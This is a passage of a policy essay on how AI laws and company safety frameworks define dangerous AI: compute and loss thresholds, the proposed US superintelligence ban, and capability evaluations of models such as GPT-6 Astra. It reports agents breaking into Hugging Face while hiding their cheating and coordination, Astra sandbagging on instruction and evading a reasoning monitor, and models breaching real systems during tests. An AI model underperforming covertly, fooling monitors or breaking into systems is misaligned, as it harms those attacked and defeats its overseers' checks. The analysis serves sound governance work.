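Loss seems to track capability better within a single company over a short period. 机器之心 gives the loss and capability scores of six Anthropic models from the second half of 2026, three of them unreleased. Ranking them by loss gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except that an internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less on capability. Kaplan's counterexamples come from a period when reinforcement learning was new and companies were applying very different amounts of it. Loss may be a fair guide to ability when the later training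 is similar, but lawmakers couldn't rely on it being similar. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026 without a comparable acceleration in capability scores.

A legal limit would also give companies a reason to make their loss look worse. Kaplan lists several ways to do so without weakening the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or adding a second training objective. This would do a company almost no commercial harm, because customers don't pay for low loss. To score worse on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Compute is harder to disguise than loss, since a company can't conceal that it ran 50,000 chips for three months without falsifying records.

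Kaplan's last objection is that if a law restricted pretraining, companies could take a smaller base model and apply more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. When Anthropic ran automated audits of four recent models, the larger models behaved somewhat better, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

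### The case for keeping compute

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Under the law's criteria, which the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* repeats, developers should be able to work out before training whether the law will apply to them, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it.

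Compute meets the first two conditions better than any available alternative, since a company can only forecast loss and can't measure capability until the model is finished. It does less well on the third, because outsiders estimate compute poorly without access to a company's records, as the public estimates for Claude show.

A high compute threshold also spares small firms. Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden them and help the richest laboratories. The revenue test already addresses much of this objection. A developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't need a safety framework, however much compute it uses. It still has to publish a basic report, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers, but these duties are modest for a company that can afford to train a model with even 10²⁵ operations.

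Revenue is also an imperfect proxy. The department is supposed to keep the definition of a large frontier developer matched to "well-resourced" developers, but a start-up with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell is well resourced and has no revenue. Such a start-up counts as large only if a company with enough revenue controls it, because the law combines the revenue of companies under common control but excludes that of minority investors.

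When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it called 10²⁶ an acceptable starting point and warned that some powerful models might not be covered. That was a reasonable position for a first law, provided that someone could change the number quickly. But the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, which then has to pass a bill. The Attorney General's power to change the threshold, which the drafters removed, would have been useful here.

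The legislature could make the law less under-inclusive without choosing a better threshold. A simple way would be to extend the law's other duties to all foundation models made by large frontier developers, as it has already done with whistleblower protections. Anthropic's smaller models would then be covered if the company has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers would have to report on minor models too, which is over-inclusive, but the law could exempt models that are clearly weaker than those already on the market. The change would still miss a company that reached the frontier without crossing the threshold.

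New York's RAISE Act has the same weakness, because it also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The agreement cut the maximum fines in the version passed that June from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington research institute, notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and has no whistleblower protections. A Claude model below the threshold would escape the main duties in California, and no whistleblower rule would cover it in New York. Illinois has since passed a law on frontier AI too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

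In November 2026 California published proposals for mandatory safety standards, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). On 7 December Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed SB 53, introduced a bill, AB 1. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), it would lower the threshold to 10²⁵, bring outside evaluators into the companies and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. Most California bills passed in 2027 will take effect in January 2028. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, by spring 2028 a company will be able to match one of today's 10²⁶ models without crossing the new threshold.

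## The proposed US ban on artificial superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make building certain AI systems punishable by prison, whereas the EU and California impose duties on companies that build advanced models. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

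| Part of the bill | Effect |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | no one may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, or a system with a listed "precursor" trait |
| Pause | work stops on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | writes safety rules, charters companies and approves advanced systems before public release |
| Penalties | up to 20 years in prison for individuals, dissolution for companies |

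*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start immediately and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The pause uses the same training-compute threshold as the EU's presumption of systemic risk, so a company could work out before training whether the pause applied. The permanent ban relies on a verbal definition instead.

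Sanders told the Associated Press that he feared a superintelligence that could "act independently of human control". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The permanent ban is therefore meant to cover roughly the systems that could escape human control and do enormous damage, and to exclude most useful AI.

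### "Match or exceed"

Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two alternative ways. The first covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. The second covers systems with "sufficient capabilities" to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining" the American government.

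Press accounts give a stricter first definition than the summary does. Cappelletti, Roll Call and Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, all use "exceeds" and don't mention matching. Stan, who links to the bill, describes a system that beats human performance in "most" domains or tasks, whereas the summary says "a broad range". Sanders and Casar issued the summary before the bill's text and may have changed the wording in between, or the reporters may have simplified it.

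The difference matters because, with "match" in the definition, a law named after superintelligence would ban AGI too.

Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with. The table shows a rough assessment of the best models on sale in late 2026 against three kinds of human and at three degrees of breadth.

| Compared with | "A broad range" of tasks | "Most" tasks | "Essentially all" tasks |
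|---|---|---|---|
| The average adult | banned | probably banned | legal |
| A practised specialist | arguably banned | probably legal | legal |
| The best person in each field | legal | legal | legal |

The top-left verdict is the easiest to reach, because the leading models already beat the average adult at a broad range of mental work. It is harder to judge whether they match specialists, because they do well on GDPval but fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. If the comparison is with the best person in each field, an AI system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis can compete in mathematics, but mathematics alone does not count as a broad range of mental work.

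Sanders and Casar announced the bill the same day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". If he meant AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, a prosecutor could have quoted him as evidence that GPT-6 Astra met the first definition. A 20-year sentence would presumably make executives more careful, and companies would have a reason to understate what their models can do.

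The phrase "can easily be modified" prevents a company from evading the ban by switching off one ability before an inspection and switching it back on afterwards. But it also makes a company responsible for abilities that nobody has yet found. If the legal line had been a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been below it on the standard setup and above it with different memory settings. The wording also doesn't specify whether the modification must be easy for the developer's engineers or for any customer with a copy.

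### "All humans" and "essentially all tasks"

Two earlier texts set the boundary elsewhere. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and calls for a prohibition on developing it. This definition falls in the bottom-right cell of the table, and the word "significantly" sets the threshold even further from today's models.

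"All humans" requires a system to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation, although no single person is both. It might even mean beating all of humanity working together. "Essentially all" allows only a few weaknesses. A system that surpassed everyone at AI research, hacking and persuasion, but was only average at architecture, teaching, comedy and a dozen other things, could plausibly escape human control, yet it would fall outside the Statement's definition. The definition is under-inclusive for the Statement's own purpose because the danger comes from a handful of abilities.

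That is less of a problem in a public appeal than in a criminal law, because nobody has to apply the Statement to a particular model. Its wording also let people sign without calling for a ban on ChatGPT. The Statement's prohibition would last only until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support, as quoted in a March 2026 draft bill that proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The September bill's ban is permanent, so only another act of Congress could lift it, even if there were strong evidence of safety.

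The other text is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of the following characteristics. The system can work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and it can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

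Sanders and Casar's first definition closely resembles the second of these conditions, standing alone. With C for systems that match people cognitively, A for autonomous ones, M for those that could modify themselves out of control, and H for those that could disempower humanity, the two definitions are

Hawley–Blumenthal: C ∩ A ∩ M

Sanders–Casar: C ∪ H

This comparison treats "most" and "a broad range" as equivalent, which makes the newer bill look better than it is. Even with that assumption, Hawley and Blumenthal's definition excludes a highly capable system that only answers questions, while Sanders and Casar's includes it. Excluding it seems right for a law about losing control, at least until somebody gives the system tools and a goal.

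The two proposals also have different consequences for the systems they cover. Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers to have advanced systems evaluated by the Department of Energy before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill's text on congress.wiki defines deployment as providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so a model that a company used only internally would not count. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so a rule about deployment would have come too late for them. The Sanders–Casar ban would also cover development, possession and internal use.

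### A narrow system that could undermine a government

Sanders and Casar's second definition is based on what a system could do to humanity, regardless of its other abilities. A hacking program that can stop tax collection, military pay and vote counting but cannot hold a conversation has no general intelligence, so it falls outside the first definition. Whether the second covers it depends on how the word "including" is read. If undermining the American government counts as one way of disempowering humanity, the program is banned. If the phrase only lists possible means, a prosecutor would still have to show that the program could disempower humanity as a whole, about 96% of which lives outside the United States.

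The first reading serves the bill's purpose better, since nobody worried about dangerous AI would want to exempt that program. But "undermining" is a broad term. A simple text generator that floods social media with false reports about polling stations arguably undermines a government, as does an ordinary program that leaks official secrets. The first reading would therefore cover software that poses no risk of escaping human control.

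A system with the abilities of a well-educated adult in every subject, and no more, meets the first definition because it matches human performance, but one such system could no more disempower humanity than one well-educated adult could. A company can run many copies, however. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, looking for answers to an assignment, and that they tried to hide their cheating and coordination. If the law treats each copy as a separate system, perhaps none has "sufficient capabilities". If it treats them as one system, a company could turn a legal product into a banned one by renting more computers.

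What counts as sufficient also depends on the defences. The same hacking program might be able to disable the government's computers in January but not in June, after engineers repaired the flaws it exploited.

### Defining a ban by its outcome

Under some readings, the bill would not cover any system until it was too late to act. If "human" means the best person in each field and "most" is read strictly, a system could take over AI research and improve its successors faster than regulators could follow, while still falling outside the definition because it was worse than the best lawyers and architects. The second definition has a different weakness, because nobody can conclusively prove that a system can disempower humanity until it does so.

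In an online discussion of how to word a ban, a lawyer who favoured banning dangerous development objected to definitions of this kind, which identify the forbidden AI by the catastrophe it would cause. The lawyer argued that law has to act before the harm, so it needs to prohibit recognisable steps towards it. Another participant proposed making it illegal to run a company that rewards its staff for increasing AGI capabilities, since a company's bonuses can encourage what its official policy forbids. The lawyer thought this could work if somebody could identify a set of capabilities that was specific but broad enough, and agreed that large companies treat fines as a cost of doing business.

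Another participant suggested replacing "AGI" with the writer Holden Karnofsky's 2021 concept of AI systems that, alone or together, could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This concept covers AI that would change the world even if it lacked general intelligence, but a regulator would still have to decide when "essentially all" those activities had been automated. A third proposal was to regulate "outcome influencing systems", a category broad enough to include a family carpentry business, which its inventor gave as an example. The inventor admitted that the term was not ready for legal use.

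The lawyer's objection applies only partly to the Sanders–Casar bill, which bans the *ability* to disempower humanity. A system would belong to the defined class as soon as it had that ability, so the definition is not a total failure. Evaluators can test for some of the component skills, such as breaking into computers, but nobody may be able to tell whether a system has the full ability, because a system capable of defeating humanity might also be capable of hiding that in a test. Nyāya philosophers preferred marks that can be known early, and this one may become visible only during a catastrophe. The sponsors seem to have expected that some systems would be discovered late, because their summary assigns the new department to supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence.

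### Precursor characteristics

To catch dangerous systems earlier, the bill would also ban any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the introduced text, which defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. One is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

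A system needs only one of these traits to be illegal. Because the bill joins its traits with "or", each added trait can only enlarge the class, whereas an added test in the Metaculus questions can only shrink it. This reduces under-inclusion but risks over-inclusion. For example, poker programs deceive humans when they bluff, and any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. Read literally, the ban on self-modification covers a program that adjusts its own settings. If the six traits are only examples, the words "could lead to" might extend the ban to better memory, or simply better mathematics.

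The ban would cover systems already in use, judging by the sponsors' own description of them. Reason notes that their press release says today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". METR had also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason allows that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the ban's wording does not qualify "automate" in the same way.

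Ganglani (2026), a software engineer, however, concludes in the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that no current model meets the bill's definition. Both conclusions could be correct, because Ganglani judges models against the definition of superintelligence, while Reason judges them against the list of precursors. The bill bans both classes, so Reason's point matters more to anyone deciding whether to keep a model running.

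The sponsors might accept this result, since they want to halt frontier development anyway, but it fits badly with the rest of their plan. The pause is temporary, and afterwards the department is supposed to approve advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. If possessing a system with such a capability is already a crime, the department could approve few advanced systems, and a company that reported the capability to get help removing it would be admitting to a crime. An exemption for developers who promptly report such a capability and stop using the model would fix this.

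Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. According to Reason, the existing bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would need a definition, and Schuett's earlier attempt at one covers a chess program that improves by playing against itself.

### Fair notice

American courts can strike down a criminal law as too vague under the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court said in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) that ordinary people must be able to understand what a criminal law prohibits, and that the law must not encourage arbitrary enforcement by leaving police and prosecutors to decide what it covers. Courts are stricter about vagueness when a law carries criminal penalties than when it imposes only civil ones.

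*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows how a legal definition based on risk can fail. A federal law set a minimum of 15 years in prison for illegally possessing a gun if the offender had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. One clause counted a crime as a violent felony if it presented a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide whether that was dangerous enough to count. They disagreed for years, and the Supreme Court struck the clause down.

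A characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence demands similar guesswork. A judge would have to imagine a chain of future inventions, estimate how likely it was, and decide what probability counts as "could", even though superintelligence has no agreed definition. But the Court in *Johnson* also said that it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A researcher who trained a model on instructions for making nerve gas, and checked that it could follow them, would have trouble claiming not to have known that the law applied. The listed traits are therefore probably safer from a vagueness challenge than the general phrase, and Congress could improve them by naming tests and scores.

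Requiring that defendants knew what they were doing can make up for some vagueness in a law, because it protects people who break the law by accident. Reason reports that the bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. That standard works well enough when the risk is clearly defined, but it works badly for "deceive humans", because every chatbot developer knows that the product can do that. Prosecutors could then charge almost any laboratory and would have to choose among them, which is the arbitrary enforcement that *Kolender* warns against.

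Companies would have a partial remedy only once the department existed and had staff, because they could then ask it for a ruling before training a model. The Supreme Court has treated the chance to get such clarification as a reason to accept less precise rules for businesses.

### The case for a wide definition

Supporters of the bill accept that the definition is contested. The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives two arguments from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy: laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

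The first argument has good precedents, even in criminal law. Since 1986 a federal act has banned "analogues" of illegal drugs, which it defines partly by a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug. Sellers can face 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the seller knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue, and the Court thought this requirement eased worries about vagueness. However, chemists can compare a new drug with a listed one, while there is no existing superintelligence to compare a model with.

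The argument about timing can be put as a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the probability that a system belongs to the target class, H the harm avoided by banning it if it does, and B the benefit lost by banning it if it doesn't. A ban is worth it when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B ÷ (B + H).

If H is 99 times B, a system should be banned once there is more than a 1% chance that it is dangerous. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Someone who believes that will reasonably accept a great deal of over-inclusion.

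This is a strong argument for stopping a doubtful system but a weak one for imprisoning its developer. At a threshold of 1%, up to 99 out of 100 banned systems could be harmless. Refusing permission to build them costs money and delays useful products, but a criminal penalty would punish people for building things that were probably safe. Congress could use the wide definition to decide who needs a licence, and reserve prison for people who build without one or lie to get it. The crime would then be easy to define, because developers know whether they have a licence.

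Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but calls the permanent ban "too broad" and naive about benchmarking. He also warns that it leaves authoritarians room "to play games with the rules". He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who had argued in *Keep the Future Human* for blocking the development of AGI and superintelligence. Under that wording, developers could build systems of "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. Work could continue on narrow tools and on systems well below the frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities.

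Moving the burden of proof to the developer makes mistakes about the boundary less harmful, since the developer of a harmless system has a way to get it approved. But Aguirre's exemption for narrow tools would cover the hacking program that could bring down a government, so that program could go ahead without any demonstration of safety. Sanders and Casar's second definition is flawed, but it might include such a program.

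### Calling all AI "superintelligence"

In the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". Roll Call reported the remark and also quoted him on 22 September saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The report describes a personal preference, with no order or legislation supporting it.

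If Trump's usage spread, "superintelligence" would cover spam filters and chess programs, leaving no common word for AI that surpasses people. The bill would keep its legal meaning because it defines the term, but the meaning of texts that rely on ordinary usage would be less secure. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate a ban on superintelligence with China's president, Xi Jinping. An agreement that used the word in Trump's sense, without defining it, would ban the technology in which he has promised to win.

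## AI companies' own thresholds for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that names particular dangers, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. None of these policies depends on a definition of AGI. For each danger, the policy sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. The thresholds resemble the precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill, but the companies test for them, and violations don't carry prison sentences. Each company also decides whether its own models meet the thresholds it wrote.

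The target class is the set of models that could cause the harms the company has committed to preventing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold is far higher than SB 53's for catastrophic risk.

### The wording of the thresholds

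OpenAI has two levels for each of three kinds of ability.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | develops zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
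| AI self-improvement | has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, while one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

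Because OpenAI compares models with the tools of 2021, a model doesn't drop below the threshold just because rivals have caught up, as can happen under the EU's verbal definition of systemic risk. The 2021 baseline also causes some over-inclusion, since a model may count as High even if it adds nothing to what anyone can already download. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remains more protective than the other company.

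OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring a danger to be measurable makes the thresholds somewhat under-inclusive, because a danger that nobody knows how to test for can be just as serious. OpenAI treats nuclear weapons as a research topic without a threshold, partly because it can't fully study them outside classified settings.

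Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. Anthropic (2026) describes the thresholds in plain language in its summaries of its autumn models. A model meets CB-1 if it would significantly help a person with only basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2, the higher threshold, concerns the development of new ones. The higher threshold for autonomy covers AI that could replace large teams of top researchers, or make their work dramatically faster, in fields where quick advances might be dangerous.

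Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework describes them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. A model reaches the level for weapons or hacking when its help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. AI research has two levels. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can fully automate, at comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI. Another level covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

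A threshold defined by expected harm fits its purpose almost by definition, but someone still has to estimate the harm. The thresholds for faster AI progress are easier to check, but a company can confirm that research has accelerated for several months only after those months have passed. OpenAI calls that part of its definition a "lagging indicator".

### From the words to a decision

Nobody can safely test whether a model lets an expert develop a new pathogen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the harmless tasks that the company uses instead. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles to a new biological weapon is designing it, so it chooses tasks that seem to need similar skills. In one test, Astra predicted which of 1,100 variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. The rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements was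 0.528, below the "indicative threshold" of 0.6 that OpenAI had set with advice from experts. Astra also fell short on three other tests of this kind, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

Any of these steps could be wrong. Design may not be the main obstacle, predicting how a harmless virus behaves may take different skills from designing a harmful one, and 0.6 may be too high. OpenAI acknowledges that such numbers are hard to set, and for three of the four tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

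The scores go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which weighs them with the other evidence using "holistic judgment". OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees the decision. In practice, these people decide whether a model is Critical, although outsiders can compare their decision with the published wording.

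### Ruling in and ruling out

Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous capability by getting it to do the dangerous task, or something at least as hard. They can rule the capability out by showing that the model fails at something easier that the dangerous task requires. Passing the easier test doesn't show whether the model has the capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's policy for complying with Californian and European law, says that some tests can help rule out a capability, but that passing them "does not establish" that a model has reached the threshold.

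Let c be a model's true ability and θ the level named in the threshold. Let L be the highest level that evaluators have seen the model reach, and U a level they have good reason to think is beyond it, so that L ≤ c < U. Then

{L ≥ θ} ⊆ {c ≥ θ} ⊆ {U > θ}.

A company that applies safeguards only to models shown to have a dangerous capability will miss dangerous models whose abilities its evaluators failed to bring out. If it also applies them to models for which nobody has ruled out the capability, it will cover some harmless ones, but this error usually does less harm. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

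Astra's scores on the tests for High capability in biology show how the two kinds of evidence differ. Because the model refuses many questions about dangerous biology, OpenAI also calculates each score counting every refusal as correct.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
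| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

A model that refused everything would get 100% in the last column, so a high adjusted score doesn't show that a model knows any biology. The adjusted score is still the right one for ruling the ability out, because someone might find a way around the refusals. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra scored above the threshold only because of the adjustment. Three of the four scores were above their thresholds, and OpenAI treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. It said that laboratory studies might later change this classification.

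Using a low score to rule out a capability also assumes that the model did its best on the test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed covertly. Astra was following instructions, so these results don't show that it has ever hidden an ability on its own, but they do make a low score weaker evidence that a capability is absent than it was for earlier models.

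### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for its earlier models, that the model could significantly help a person with basic technical training make such a weapon. It had not established that the model could do so.

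The policy then in force, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, supported that decision. A model could keep the lighter ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model just below a threshold needed the same protection as one above it. The policy didn't define "sufficiently far away", so the boundary was still vague, but it had moved to where mistakes did less harm. If Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to such a model, it didn't have to show that the model could do without them, but it did have to check that the model didn't need stronger ones.

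Treating a model as meeting CB-1 began as a precaution and has become routine. By October 2026 Anthropic did so even for Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, on the basis of automated tests alone. It ruled out CB-2 because Haiku 5.5 was well below several larger models in this area, none of which had reached CB-2. That inference is safe only if the smaller model is weaker at every relevant task. But Haiku 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic checked this exception and found that the model struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

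### Claude Opus 4.6 and the work of a researcher

Anthropic was less cautious about AI research in February 2026. A model met the company's threshold at the time if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" there. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out. On one test, which involves making a piece of code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work.

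Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. At first, eleven had thought such a replacement unlikely, three had thought it likely with improvements, and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had not called it unlikely, some of whose answers had seemed inconsistent, and found that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

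Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thought this went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy, which he said would probably have required a temporary halt to development. Other critics objected that the question asked staff only whether the replacement was more than 50% likely. The result of none out of 16 therefore did little to rule it out, since all 16 could have put the chance at 30%. The follow-up also covered only the five who had said yes, so it could not correct any mistaken no answers.

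The judgement may still have been right, since staff reported that the model had trouble managing a week-long task by itself and revised its plans poorly when it learned something new. Crossing the threshold would also have required only ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. But Anthropic described a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult", and it counted Opus 4.6 as below the threshold even though it had counted a model in the same position as above it in 2025.

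### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

The benchmark results alone would not have justified the second statement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the answers. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a version of the test from 20 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6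 Sol on this version and used two previously unknown flaws.

The best evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra took over a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

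This is convincing evidence of ability to attack well-defended software, but it fits the threshold's wording only loosely. The two laboratory targets OpenAI describes are not by themselves "many" critical systems. The security company Irregular found further zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases in its own tests of Astra, which strengthens the case for Critical. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. If "hardened" in the threshold means what Irregular means by "fully hardened", the case for Critical is much weaker. OpenAI's own summary of the threshold uses the phrases "well-protected" systems and no person "guiding each step", which are easier to satisfy than the original wording.

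OpenAI therefore interpreted its definition broadly, and as a result it delayed parts of Astra's development and release and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. This counts against the suspicion that a company will always interpret its thresholds in its own favour. Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era" at the launch two days later did not commit the company to any such delays or restrictions.

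The policy was weaker on what OpenAI had to do once a model reached the Critical threshold. The 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards required at that level, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model got there. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. Meanwhile, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, encryption of the model and monitoring of all the model's tool use, and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient. The threshold had been public for 16 months, but OpenAI decided which safeguards to require in a few weeks, with a finished product waiting.

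### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026, models being tested for hacking ability broke into real organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

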